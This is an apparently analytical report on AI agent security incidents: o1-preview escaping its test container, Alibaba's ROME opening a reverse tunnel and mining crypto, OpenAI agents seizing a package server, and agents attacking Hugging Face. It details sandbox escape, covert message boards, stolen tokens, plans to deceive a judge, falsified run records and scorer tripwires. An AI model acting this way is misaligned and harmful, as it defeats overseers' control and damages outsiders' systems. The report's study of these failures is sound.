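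If the same host had also held a customer's database, in a container or an ordinary directory, the model's actions would have been a plain breach, even if it took only the flag. The model could have found the API with the same scan and started a container with the same kind of command. But the boundary would have been protecting the customer's data, and control of the daemon would have let the model reach that data without the customer's permission. The owner would have had to check whether anyone had copied or altered the records.

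OpenAI's account doesn't mention the model considering who else might depend on the host. The model did look at the list of containers, but only to find the broken one. The harmless outcome therefore reflects how OpenAI had arranged its machines, and is weak evidence of what the model would have done on a host with something valuable on it.

### How OpenAI interpreted it

OpenAI called the behaviour "benign" and said it fell within the system administration and troubleshooting it expected models to do. It also said the example reflected "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking". Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources or access, because these help with almost any goal. OpenAI said the model found its goal impossible, gathered more resources (access to the Docker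 host), and used them to reach the goal in an unexpected way.

These two descriptions are compatible. An administrator who gets into a host to restart a failed container also acquires access to finish a job. The main differences from the model are that someone gave the administrator that job and that the administrator would report the fault instead of printing the answer.

The episode is weak evidence of power seeking, though. OpenAI describes one attempt in detail, out of at least 1,200 that each model made, and doesn't give a rate for such behaviour. The model used its access for its assigned task, and nothing in the account suggests that it tried to keep or extend that access. The episode is better evidence for instrumental convergence, because that idea doesn't require an agent to want power for its own sake.

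OpenAI also saw the episode as part of a wider pattern. It found that better reasoning contributed to more reward hacking, particularly on tasks that were underspecified or that bugs had made impossible. Most of the solutions that o1-preview and o1-mini, a smaller model, found to the hacking challenges were shortcuts that the contest organizers hadn't foreseen. Many of these may have been fair, since much of hacking consists of finding a way in that the designer overlooked. In one challenge, the organizers expected an advanced Python technique, and the model succeeded with a simple one.

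### The December card

A second *o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), dated December 5, covered o1, the successor to o1-preview. OpenAI again rated the cybersecurity risk as Low and said it had not observed the reward hacking on cybersecurity tasks that it had seen with o1-preview.

This is less reassuring than it sounds. The o1 that OpenAI tested was a near-final version with safety training, while the o1-preview that used the Docker host had none of that additional training. The difference in behavior could come from the training, the model, chance or the test environment. The episode required a failed container and an open API, so if OpenAI had fixed both by December, even the original model could not have repeated it.

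There was also some doubt about which model the results described. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee known as Roon, who said the company had run these evaluations on an earlier version that followed instructions less well than the released o1.

Other results in the December card suggest that o1 still had the underlying tendency. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, told o1 to pursue a goal strongly and let it discover that it would be shut down for doing so. The model tried to disable what it took to be its oversight in 5% of runs, compared with 4% for o1-preview. Apollo designed these scenarios to provoke such behaviour, so the rates are little guide to ordinary use. But they make it hard to treat the lack of tampering in o1's hacking exercises as proof that it would not tamper with its environment elsewhere.

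### A broken task, a persistent model and an open path

The episode combined three conditions that recur in various forms in later cases. The first was a task that the model could not complete as intended. A person would probably have reported that the target was down. But a scorer that checks only for a flag gives no credit for an accurate bug report, so an agent that stops after reporting the problem gets the same score as one that never tried. The Beam model's staged tests also suggest this.

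The second condition was persistence, which OpenAI had wanted. OpenAI says that training teaches the o1 models to try different strategies and recognize their mistakes, and 60 rounds of tool use left plenty of room for that after the first connection failed. By 2026, developers were asking for much more persistence. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* recounts that the long-task model whose internal use OpenAI paused had responded to the limits of its sandbox by trying to get out.

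Neither condition would have mattered much if the API had been closed. The model would have used up its 60 rounds on a broken container, and OpenAI would have had a failed run and a bug to fix. The open API led to a machine that, by OpenAI's account, held nothing worth protecting. In July 2026, agents were again looking for a way around a test, and the open path led to another company's systems. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that those agents were trying to fool the scorer.

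## Cryptocurrency mining during training: Alibaba's ROME

A research team affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, traced cryptocurrency mining on its training servers to one of its own agents. It is much harder to say what this agent gained than what o1-preview gained by taking control of its test host, which was a flag. The team described the incident in a few paragraphs of a long technical paper, published in December 2025, on a coding model called ROME. The paper attracted little notice until the following March, when, according to The Cryptonomist (2026), Alexander Long, the head of the AI research firm Pluralis, highlighted the passages on X.

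### The model and its training

ROME is a small model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. heise online's *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training* describes it as based on Alibaba's Qwen3 and intended mainly for writing and repairing software. It solved 57.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, which is better than the 46.3% for a Qwen coding model of the same size but weak by late 2026 standards.

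The team first trained ROME on code and on recordings of stronger models, including Claude and a much larger Qwen model, working in sandboxes. For reinforcement learning, the last stage, the team kept roughly 2,000 tasks of moderate difficulty from about 60,000 candidates. ROME earned a reward only if its work passed every test.

To prevent reward hacking, the team kept the test files out of the sandbox until the agent had finished. When building tasks, it also had a separate language model look for ways to pass the tests without achieving the real goal. These precautions protected the score but didn't prevent the cryptocurrency mining.

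### From firewall alert to training log

Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers. Some alerts were for attempts to probe or reach machines on the internal network, and others were for traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The LessWrong post *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons* reprints the team's account.

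The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) reports that the team at first took this for a conventional security breach, suspecting an outside intruder or misconfigured rules for outgoing traffic. That was a sensible guess, since Trend Micro's *Groups Target Alibaba ECS Instances for Cryptojacking* describes criminals who disabled the security software on rented Alibaba servers and installed XMRig, a common mining program.

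But the violations recurred at irregular times across multiple runs. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with its system records and training logs, and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was running code. The logs of those episodes showed the agent issuing the commands that led to the traffic.

The agent may not have been ROME. The team wrote only of "the agent", in a part of the paper about preparing training data. One commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that the agents at that stage may have been the stronger models whose work ROME learned from. But the passage also mentions reinforcement learning logs and says the behaviour arose during "iterative RL optimization". News reports named ROME without mentioning the ambiguity.

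### Why a tunnel is worse than a miner

The team singled out two actions. In what it called the most striking instance, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud server to an outside internet address. SSH is the standard encrypted method for controlling a computer remotely. Normally an administrator connects from outside, and a firewall can refuse the connection. In a reverse tunnel, the inside machine starts the connection, and whoever controls the outside machine can then send traffic back through it. A firewall that mainly screens incoming connections may not stop this.

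The agent also used GPUs, the processors on which AI models train, to mine cryptocurrency. Mining means doing huge numbers of repetitive calculations to earn newly issued coins. The team said the mining diverted computing power from training, raised costs and exposed the team to legal trouble. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) and Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) both describe the mining as an attempt, but the team's wording implies that it succeeded for some time.

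The tunnel is more serious than the mining. The harm from mining is proportional to the processor time it uses, and mostly stops when somebody kills the program. A tunnel that stays open for a few minutes can give an outsider access to everything the server can reach. The team didn't say who controlled the machine at the other end, or whether anyone used the connection to get in.

If the team's account is accurate, this was a security breach under the working definition. The firewall protected a company network, nobody had authorized the tunnel or the mining, and the mining used real processors. The victim was the agent's own developer, or at least its cloud provider.

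### What reward it could have earned

Calling the behavior reward hacking is harder to justify, because the reward came only from passing tests and mining cryptocurrency doesn't help pass them. A tunnel could help if the machine at the other end supplied answers, but the team didn't report this. It said that the task prompts hadn't asked for mining or tunneling and that the tasks didn't require either.

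Training can still give credit to an action that did nothing to earn it. The team's algorithm divides an episode into chunks, each usually ending in a command or another use of a tool. In a successful episode, every chunk gets a credit of

γ^Δ × R

where R is the final reward, Δ is the number of chunks between this one and the end, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor no greater than 1. Suppose γ is 0.95 and the agent starts a miner 20 chunks before it finishes a correct repair. That command gets 36% as much credit as the last one, although it had nothing to do with the repair.

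Over many episodes, this credit should roughly cancel out if mining doesn't affect whether the repair succeeds, because whatever the agent does instead of mining receives just as much credit. On average, the reward then neither encourages nor discourages mining, though a few lucky episodes could make it more common for a while. The irregular timing of the alerts fits this explanation slightly better than one in which mining increased the reward, since a rewarded behaviour should have become more common as training went on.

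So the incident was probably a breach without a reward hack, unless some detail of the tasks made the mining useful.

### Rival explanations

The team called the actions "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use under RL optimization". The LessWrong post took this to mean the model had concluded that money would help with its task. Semafor similarly connected the case to convergent instrumental goals, which also came up in the o1-preview case.

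This interpretation reads a lot into the word "instrumental", which may mean that the agent wanted resources for a purpose, or only that the actions happened along the way while it used its tools. Several commenters objected that the team had given no evidence of a motive. Another reported that an employee of Pangram, an AI-text detection company, had run the paper through its detector, which flagged the incident passage as AI-written but not most of the rest. The story could still be true if AI wrote the passage, but the result is another reason not to base a theory of the model's goals on the passage's exact wording.

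Undirected exploration could explain the behavior without any motive. Reinforcement learning depends on the model trying varied actions, and an agent with a command line and an open network can try many. But a working tunnel needs an outside machine that accepts the connection, and mining normally needs an account to receive the coins. An agent is unlikely to obtain either by trying commands at random.

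ROME could have learned how to mine cryptocurrency and open a reverse tunnel from its training data. The team trained it on about a million public code repositories and drew tasks from command-line sessions on developer forums. This material probably includes mining scripts, and reverse tunnels are an ordinary tool for administrators. An agent reproducing such a script might also copy the address and account in it. This would explain how ROME knew which commands to use, but not why it ran them during an unrelated task.

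In another LessWrong thread, *sfv's Shortform*, sfv asked whether the tunnel was an attempt at self-exfiltration, meaning that the model tried to copy itself out. A commenter suggested that an outsider might be to blame after all, because the agent might have installed a malicious software package. They argued that a reverse tunnel is almost useless to an agent already inside Alibaba Cloud, but very useful to an attacker who wants to get in, look around and mine cryptocurrency.

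This explanation fits the published evidence well. If an agent installs a package that contains a hidden miner, the traffic will begin during that episode, and the log will show the agent issuing the command that led to it. The traffic will stop when the sandbox closes and return when another episode installs the same package. The authors wrote that the prompts had not requested tunnelling or mining, which is a narrower claim than heise online's report that they ruled out prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the agent reads) and any other manipulation. A malicious package could start mining without a prompt requesting it.

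The main argument against this explanation is that the team had the logs. Researchers who read the commands should have been able to tell whether the agent had configured a miner or only installed a package, and they concluded that it had acted "proactively". One commenter couldn't imagine competent researchers getting this wrong, but another thought they could.

A later post on X, which commenters attribute to Alibaba, gives another version. It says that a model assigned to investigate abnormal processor use on a server decided to simulate a cryptocurrency miner to "construct a suspicious process scenario". The post also says that monitoring caught this immediately, and that it happened in a strictly isolated sandbox with no effect outside it.

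In this version the mining is related to the task. An agent asked to find the cause of a nonexistent problem might create the problem itself. If the scorer accepted the planted process as the answer, this would be reward hacking on an impossible task, much as with o1-preview. It is not known whether any scorer did so. One commenter thought instead that a stronger model had been staging an attack for ROME to investigate.

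But the post is difficult to reconcile with the paper. The paper says the behaviour occurred outside the intended sandbox, describes a tunnel to an external address, and reports that the team first misread the alerts and then saw them recur. The post, as the commenters quote it, doesn't mention the tunnel. It may describe only one of several episodes. If it describes the whole incident, the paper greatly overstated what happened, and there may have been no breach.

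The agent's commands probably led to the unauthorized traffic, because the team matched two independent sets of records. It is unclear why the agent issued them, but the tunnel suggests a malicious package or a copied script more than a plan to get rich.

### Evidence the team did not release

A few records would settle most of this, and the team published none of them:

- **The tunnel's destination.** An address that security companies associate with malware would point to an outside attacker, while one from a public script would suggest imitation.
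- **The commands.** They would show whether the agent configured the miner itself or only installed something that contained it.
- **The account for the coins.** If it belonged to a known criminal group or an employee, the agent was at most a means.
- **The tasks and their scores.** A security task would support the later post. If episodes with mining succeeded more often than other attempts at the same task, the mining may have earned reward.

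The team also didn't report how many episodes were affected, although it says it statistically analysed the logs of its whole dataset. Without that count, we can't use this case to estimate the chance of a breach per run. The team didn't say how much processor time the mining used, or how an agent in a coding sandbox got access to GPUs.

Forecasters on Manifold, a prediction market, have bet on whether the AI was really responsible, but their odds can't settle the question. A commenter warned that the market would resolve to yes if no new evidence appeared before 2028, so a high price may mean only that traders expect no new evidence by then.

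### New training data and tighter limits

The team's response focused on training data. The team sorted the problems it had found into three groups: harmful actions, failures to stay within limits that people had set, and behaviour that was deceptive or hard to audit. It then collected, bought and generated examples of each.

A purpose-built system planted these hazards in otherwise ordinary tasks, using misleading prompts, malicious files in a code project, or tools with harmful side effects. A code-editing task, for example, might steer the agent towards changing protected system files as a quick way to finish. The team paired such tasks with model solutions that avoided the hazard, for use in later training.

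This training may well make a model more careful, but the team reported no test of whether it did. All the published benchmark results measure how well ROME completes tasks. The training also doesn't match the problem as the team described it, because many of the new examples teach an agent to resist being lured into harmful actions, while the team maintained that nothing had prompted the mining. The training fits the problem much better if a malicious package was responsible.

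Axios reports that the researchers also placed tighter restrictions on the model. The paper's account of the response describes no change to the sandboxes or the firewall, so it's unclear whether another agent could open the same tunnel. Blocking all outgoing connections that a task doesn't need would have stopped both the tunnel and the mining traffic, whatever caused them.

### Why the reward could not reveal it

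Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* describes the incident as a breakout, and how the team noticed it is at least as important. The team wrote that the first sign "came not from training curves but from production-grade security telemetry".

The mining would not be expected to show up in the training curves, because an agent that repairs the software and also mines coins passes the same tests as one that only repairs the software. If it fails the tests, the episode looks like any other failure. The team's filters discarded episodes with unreliable rewards, such as those in which a tool had malfunctioned, but a mining episode could have a reliable reward. Developers can look for ordinary cheating by comparing the score with the quality of the work, but this check can miss mining because the work could be good and the score deserved.

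The firewall detected the activity because it monitored network traffic rather than the agent's score. Its alerts did not show that an agent was involved, and the training logs alone had raised no alarm. The team needed both records to trace the activity to the agent, with timestamps accurate enough to match them. A developer that keeps its security records and training logs in separate departments might have spent much longer looking for an intruder.

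Mining and tunnelling are also relatively easy to spot, since mining traffic is distinctive and a coding task rarely requires a connection to an unknown address. If an agent had misused an internal service it was supposed to contact, its traffic would have looked much more like normal work.

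## A shared package server taken over: OpenAI, May to July 2026

OpenAI's agents misused Artifactory, an internal package server, for two months in 2026. OpenAI let sandboxed agents contact the server so that they could install software. By early July, agents had used it to leave each other messages, reach the internet and run their own commands on the server.

Almost everything known about these two months comes from OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mostly covers July 7 to 13, and its investigators saw only one transcript from before the July repair.

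### Why isolated agents had a package server

Packages normally come from public registries, and a sandbox would need an internet connection to reach these directly. Instead, the sandboxes requested packages from Artifactory, which downloaded them, kept copies and passed them on. OpenAI says it chose this arrangement to allow necessary installations while reducing direct outside access and making the system more reliable.

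Artifactory therefore needed its own internet connection, and an agent's isolation from the internet depended on Artifactory refusing to fetch anything except packages.

Many sandboxes also used the same Artifactory server, with the same credential. Agents with no direct connection were therefore isolated from each other only if Artifactory never showed one agent what another had left there. Artifactory was designed to help teams of programmers share packages, not to keep its users apart. METR notes that it doesn't keep users' activity separate, and that agents could see what others were installing before any of them tried to communicate.

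Agents can pass messages through a server that only provides downloads if it records the names of the pages users request. One agent requests a page with an invented name that contains a message, and the next agent to browse the records can read it. METR found agents doing this in July.

### From a missing file to a message board

On May 8, during a training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. It had no internet access, so OpenAI had unintentionally set it an impossible task. After reasoning for a long time, the agent tried to make Artifactory fetch outside material, using server-side request forgery. The attempt failed but left a file on the server. OpenAI also lists a file that agents wrote on April 20 as a key event, but doesn't explain what the file was for.

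Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, which covers an early August talk by OpenAI researchers, describes the May 8 task as a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's later technical report describes the spreadsheet task instead. The difference matters because an agent in a hacking test has at least been told to attack something. In *What Happened*, thezvi writes that the models built their message board "without the excuse of 'they were doing a cyber eval'".

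An agent in another training run left the first message on Artifactory on May 12. It needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach, and reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have it. The message read: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The agent apparently thought an answer was unlikely, since the chain of thought that OpenAI published ends with "but likely no".

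The next day, other agents probing the server found such notes and began to leave their own. Nextgov's *OpenAI agents rebuilt internal message board in lead-up to Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that some agents eventually assigned work to one another or left scripts for another agent to continue where they had stopped.

The agents created this message board using a shared credential that OpenAI had given them to install packages, which also let them write files. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) describes it as "an upload credential left behind". JFrog makes Artifactory and has an interest in blaming the setup rather than the product, but OpenAI agrees that the agents built the board without exploiting a vulnerability. A download-only credential would probably have prevented this first board, but not messages hidden in the names of requests.

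Also on May 13, an agent in the same training experiment looked for the missing protein file. This one could browse the web through WebCache, a separate OpenAI service that gave some tasks internet access under central controls. When public searches failed, the agent guessed that the exercise came from Hugging Face. It then tried to find the file there using a Hugging Face user's publicly exposed access token.

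### Reaching the internet, then taking the server

By May 26, agents had managed to make Artifactory send requests to outside addresses, a technique that had failed on May 8. They relied partly on information from the message board.

That evening, agents in an unrelated research workload went further through WebCache, finding six exposed Hugging Face tokens and using them to create a repository. One agent also set up a small application on Hugging Face's hosting service to relay web requests. Five minutes later, agents used it to search Google for a file they had been trying to download. Such a relay can defeat limits on which sites an agent may visit, because the controls may detect only a connection to the relay. OpenAI has found no evidence that this activity was connected to the July break-in.

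Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI began training a "highly persistent" model on June 11 and that the model had access to Artifactory and the messages there. By June 17, agents were also exchanging messages on a second Artifactory server. On the morning of June 26, one agent posted explicit instructions for getting Artifactory to make outside requests.

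Agents working on ExploitGym took over the server that evening. ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. An old Artifactory feature for renewing access had a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker didn't know about. The agents used this flaw to exchange the shared credential for an administrator's. Within about 20 minutes, they had created two administrator accounts of their own, which would remain after the episode ended.

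Later that night they added a plugin, a script that extends what the server can do. OpenAI's first confirmed record of a plugin running dates from June 29. From then on, agents could run their own commands on a machine OpenAI had provided for downloading packages.

METR's investigators saw only one early transcript, from the agent believed to have been the first to gain administrator access. In it, the agent comes across the message board and realizes that agents with different tasks are using it to help one another.

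### Where misuse became a breach

The table applies the three questions that define a breach to each step.

| Date | What agents did | Boundary protects more than the score? | Owner's authority missing? | Real resource affected? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 8 | Tried to get online through the server | Yes | Yes | Barely, one stray file | Attempted breach |
| May 12–13 | Left notes for one another | Partly, since isolation also helps oversight | Unclear, since OpenAI had granted the access for another purpose | Yes, shared storage | Misuse |
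| May 13 | Tried a stranger's Hugging Face token | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Breach if the token opened anything private |
| May 26 | Reached the internet through a flaw in the server | Yes | Yes | Yes, the server's connection | Breach |
| May 26 | Created a repository and a relay with strangers' tokens | Yes | Yes | Yes, outsiders' accounts | Breach |
| June 26 to July 4 | Held administrator access and ran commands | Yes | Yes | Yes, the whole server | Breach |
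| July 4 | Overloaded the server until it failed | Yes | Yes | Yes, its availability | Breach |

Leaving notes was misuse at most, but agents had already committed a security breach a month before they took over the server, when they exploited a software flaw that let them send requests through Artifactory to any address on the internet. OpenAI had allowed Artifactory to make outside connections, and agents caused it to make one whenever they asked for a new package, but permission to request a package doesn't cover requests to any address. The network boundary also protected more than the score, since it kept agents away from other people's systems.

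That mattered because agents were already using the tokens to act through outsiders' accounts in May, about six weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face. The known harm was small, amounting to some unwanted repositories and applications. Still, the account holders had no part in OpenAI's training and had not agreed to any of it.

The outage is a less obvious case. By July 4, agents had spent more than a week using the server in ways that OpenAI had never authorized. If they had overloaded it simply by installing too many packages, the outage would have been an ordinary capacity problem.

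### The warnings in May and June

On June 27, the day after the takeover, the monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which one machine checks which services other machines offer. OpenAI's on-call staff judged that the alert was no reason to stop the run. Responders found the message board and also worked out that the ExploitGym agents were using Artifactory to get into other parts of the network.

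OpenAI gives no reason for letting the run continue. A plausible reason is that scanning looks normal in a hacking test, where agents are supposed to look for weaknesses. But these agents were scanning OpenAI's research network, and a package server is not a practice target. The responders apparently didn't discover the administrator accounts, since OpenAI says they found evidence of an unauthorized account only when they investigated again in July.

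If OpenAI had stopped the run on June 27 and examined the server, it could probably have shut the agents out before the first confirmed plugin ran two days later. It would almost certainly have avoided the outage. Doing so might not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the agents in that attack used a different flaw, but it would at least have given OpenAI more time to understand how its agents were communicating.

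In late May, an internal team had already seen an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists this sighting and the June alert among the signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

The LessWrong post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* claims that a team saw the board on multiple occasions and decided not to interfere, halt work or tell senior staff. That fairly describes part of what happened in June, when someone did decide to let the run continue. For May, OpenAI says only that the team observed the activity and that the leaders who handled the July incident didn't understand the board's significance. The team may have weighed the risk and accepted it, or it may not have seen a risk. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties,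 and Other Equitable Relief* covers both possibilities by alleging that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped.

### The July repair

Late on July 4, heavy agent activity made Artifactory unavailable. An alert followed on July 5, and this time responders found the unauthorized account, the plugins and changes to the server's configuration. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

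A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 UTC on July 6, less than six hours after the time OpenAI lists for the security incident. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new tasks, blocked the vulnerable feature, limited the kinds of requests agents could make, and reported the flaw to JFrog. Around midday, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on July 7.

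JFrog praises the speed of this work, saying OpenAI had a fully patched system "less than two days after the first security event", and argues that speed of repair is now the leading factor in security. JFrog apparently counts from the outage. But agents had held administrator access for nine days before responders discovered it, and had first reached the internet through Artifactory about six weeks before the discovery.

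The quick repair didn't keep the agents out for long either. At 00:06 UTC on July 8, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, an agent used it to reach a public bug-tracking site, and later that day agents had a new message board.

### What the repair missed

The repair closed the route that agents had used to become administrators. Artifactory still had its own internet connection, and many sandboxes still shared it. OpenAI had narrowed the requests that agents could make to the server, but still relied on it to block any others that would let them reach the internet or each other's sandboxes.

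OpenAI also hadn't set out to stop the messaging. According to Nextgov's account of the August talk, the company deleted the message board as part of the repair, but according to OpenAI's later account, the rebuild cleared the board as a side effect. The difference matters because a team that had understood the board would have had reason to look for other ways to leave messages on the new server. One way was to create a folder with the message as its name, which required no login, so removing the shared credential didn't prevent it.

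The behaviour returned easily, according to METR's reconstruction. An agent on an ExploitGym task had concluded that it couldn't capture the flag in the intended way, because the flaw it had to exploit could never reveal the flag. While searching Artifactory for anything useful, it had found that it could create folders there. About seven hours later, it realized that it could put a request for help in a folder name, and did so. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the folders as a message board.

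This agent didn't know that others had already started a different board that day, using another method. It repeated the sequence from May almost exactly: it couldn't complete its task, searched the server, discovered by accident that it could write there, and left a note. Deleting the old messages could not prevent this, because agents could have the idea without reading them.

The models may also have been more inclined to try it by then. OpenAI says the agents that built the new board came from a model that had trained while the old board was in use. thezvi criticizes the company for patching one exploit and continuing to train models that had learned with the board available. That criticism is reasonable, but the return of the behaviour doesn't by itself show that training with the board caused it, since the agents in May arrived at the same solution to the same obstacle with no established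 board to learn from.

OpenAI could have stopped giving agents impossible tasks, made it acceptable for them to give up, or separated their access to packages. It did none of these before testing resumed on July 7. It began blocking sandboxes' access to Artifactory on July 20, after agents had used the new board to organize the attack on Hugging Face.

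## The break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026

When OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on July 7, it launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, the test in which agents had taken over the package server in June. Some had large enough budgets to run for days. By July 13, about 700 of the agents had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face that reached its production systems, which serve real users.

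### What ExploitGym tests

The *ExploitGym* benchmark (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) has 898 tasks built from real flaws that developers have since fixed: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the JavaScript engine of Chromium-based browsers, and 193 in the Linux kernel. Each task gives the agent the source code, a description of the flaw, and an input that triggers it. Often the input only crashes the program. The agent must build on that input to run its own commands on a separate target machine, where it can read the flag.

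In the published design, an agent must capture the flag using the assigned flaw. A language model reads the record of the run and judges whether the agent did so or found an easier way in. In the team's tests, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but used the assigned flaw for only 120 of them. In a few runs, an agent decided that the assigned flaw was useless and searched the target for new ones.

Wang and colleagues also restricted the agents' network access to a short list of sites, partly to stop them from cheating by searching the web. OpenAI, two of whose employees co-authored the paper, ran the benchmark on its own infrastructure, where agents could reach the shared package server.

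Two OpenAI models took part in the attack. METR attributes about 95% of the agents to an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests to measure what the models could do without them.

### How many tasks were impossible

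OpenAI says that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), despite many attempts. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as one of the other 700.

Part of the reason may be that agents on unsolved tasks ran for longer. An agent that solves its task can submit and stop, while one that can't may continue until its budget runs out. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they could work. But the longer runs are still an effect of the tasks, since an agent with a solvable task has less reason to spend days looking around.

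METR gives a higher figure for impossible tasks, about 30% to 40%, and attributes it to "the authors", apparently ExploitGym's. ExploitGym acknowledges that some of the flaws may be unexploitable but gives no percentage. A more exact figure is hard to give because some tasks have no known solution.

The two figures probably measure different things. METR calls a task impossible if the assigned flaw can't be used to attack the target. An agent can still capture the flag in such a task through another flaw, as GPT-5.5 did 90 times in the published tests. If OpenAI counted any captured flag as a solution, some of the 700 "solved" tasks were impossible as intended. At 30% to 40%, roughly 270 to 360 tasks were impossible, so 70 to 160 of them would have to be among the solved tasks, which is plausible. If OpenAI counted only solutions that used the assigned flaw, at most 22% of the tasks could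 be impossible, and the two figures contradict each other.

Some unsolved tasks may also be possible but very hard. As of May, the models in the published tests had together solved 239 tasks, leaving 659 unsolved. OpenAI later counted 198 unsolved tasks. Its count may use a looser standard and certainly includes newer models, but the drop shows that "never solved" is weak evidence that a task can't be solved.

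### A flag they could compute but not use

An agent with an impossible task could pass only by cheating, and cheating looked easy at first. METR's account of what the agents wrote on the board and in their chains of thought shows why they didn't stop there:

1. **They worked out how to compute the flags.** A program generated each flag from information about the task and a secret value called a seed. Within an hour of the main board's first message, an agent suggested that OpenAI had left the seed at its published default. Another agent later extracted its real flag and found that it matched the prediction. Any agent could now produce its flag without attacking the target.
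2. **They believed that a computed flag would fail.** Their instructions told them to use only the assigned flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. They had also read the ExploitGym paper, which describes the judge that reads each run.
3. **They worried about having seen the flag at all.** If the judge looked for the flag's first appearance in the record, it would find the computed one, and any later capture would look staged. Agents called this being "poisoned" and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at their own flags.
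4. **They set out to deceive the judge.** They needed to make a capture look legitimate, and the poisoned ones also needed to hide that they had already known the flag.

However, OpenAI had never set up the judge. A computed flag would have earned full marks, so the agents spent days trying to defeat a check that didn't exist. Their mistake was reasonable, because both the instructions and the published design indicated that there would be a judge.

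One agent began coordinating much of the work, and for a time it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Some agents built versions of their targets that they could defeat using the assigned flaw, and tried unsuccessfully to get the test system to load these in place of the real ones. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their runs. Some managed small alterations, but METR found no case in which an agent erased evidence of its earlier cheating.

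Other agents tried to find out how the scorer worked, but it ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and could no longer act. So they left behind scripts that would report to the board when the scorer read the flag. The information could help only agents that were still running, and a faulty script could ruin the score of the agent that left it. The agent that invented these tripwires deleted its own tripwire minutes before submitting, because it judged that the risk outweighed the benefit.

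Poisoned agents had less to lose, so coordinators recruited them for the riskiest experiments. One volunteer got permission for a test only by agreeing to "permadeath", the permanent loss of its target and almost certainly of its score. By the end of this work, agents had learned the beginning of the scorer's start command, but METR saw no general method for fooling the scorer.

If the agents had known that nobody was checking how they got the flag, many would probably have submitted the computed one and stopped. The worst result for OpenAI would then have been a badly inflated benchmark score. There is still good reason to check how an agent got its flag, since a real judge could have caught the computed ones. But when a task is impossible and the agent won't give up, a stricter scorer can give it more reason to attack something else.

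### From a locked dataset to administrative access

The search that led to Hugging Face began on the morning of July 9, when the agent that had started the main board noticed a dataset hosted there. It contained records of another model, GLM-5, attempting CyberGym, a similar benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. The dataset's owner had to approve each reader, so the agent asked on the board whether anyone had a Hugging Face credential.

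That morning, agents also broke into a CyberGym service that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running without requiring a login. The agents got the service to run their commands, then used it to reach the internet more freely than they could through the package server. Modal confirmed that its own platform was intact. But the customer hadn't agreed to any of this, so the agents had breached an outsider's system two days before they got into Hugging Face's servers.

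The 14 credentials that an agent posted on July 10 belonged to individual Hugging Face users and didn't give access to the company's internal systems. For the rest of that day, agents requested access to private datasets through the normal process. A few requests succeeded, others went unanswered, and Hugging Face rejected some agents as bots.

At 04:38 UTC on July 11, an agent got past these limits with a dataset built to misuse Hugging Face's preview service. When the server opened the dataset, it returned some of its own private files, including production credentials. Another agent repeated the attack and posted the method on the board. METR looked at 533 agents that had been active on the board before the attack and found that over 90% joined in, though some may have done so only briefly.

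At 16:07, an agent ran a command on one of the workers, the containers in which Hugging Face processes uploaded datasets. Agents then installed a script that checked a public dataset every five seconds for new commands, so that they could control many workers at once. By OpenAI's count, they eventually ran code on 41 production workers.

They also used the credentials they found there to reach other systems. Around midnight, one agent obtained administrator-equivalent access to a cluster, a group of machines that software manages together, but could only list the cluster's contents. Early on July 12, agents started a container in a connected cluster with full access to the underlying machine, which showed that they could change Hugging Face's systems as well as read them. OpenAI says the agents went from one worker to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

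At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process ended their runs, since the agents hadn't discussed running out of budget together.

The remaining agents continued for more than a day. They collected database credentials, connected the Modal customer's computer to Hugging Face's corporate network, and downloaded four private code repositories. On July 13, one agent changed a private repository and submitted a draft of the change with a harmless-looking description. The submission caused Hugging Face's automated testing system to run the agent's code. The change never reached released software. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access the same day.

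Over the whole period, about 1,200 agents used the main message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's figure of roughly 700 attackers includes agents that only searched the internet for exposed credentials, so not all of them broke into a server.

### Hugging Face's account

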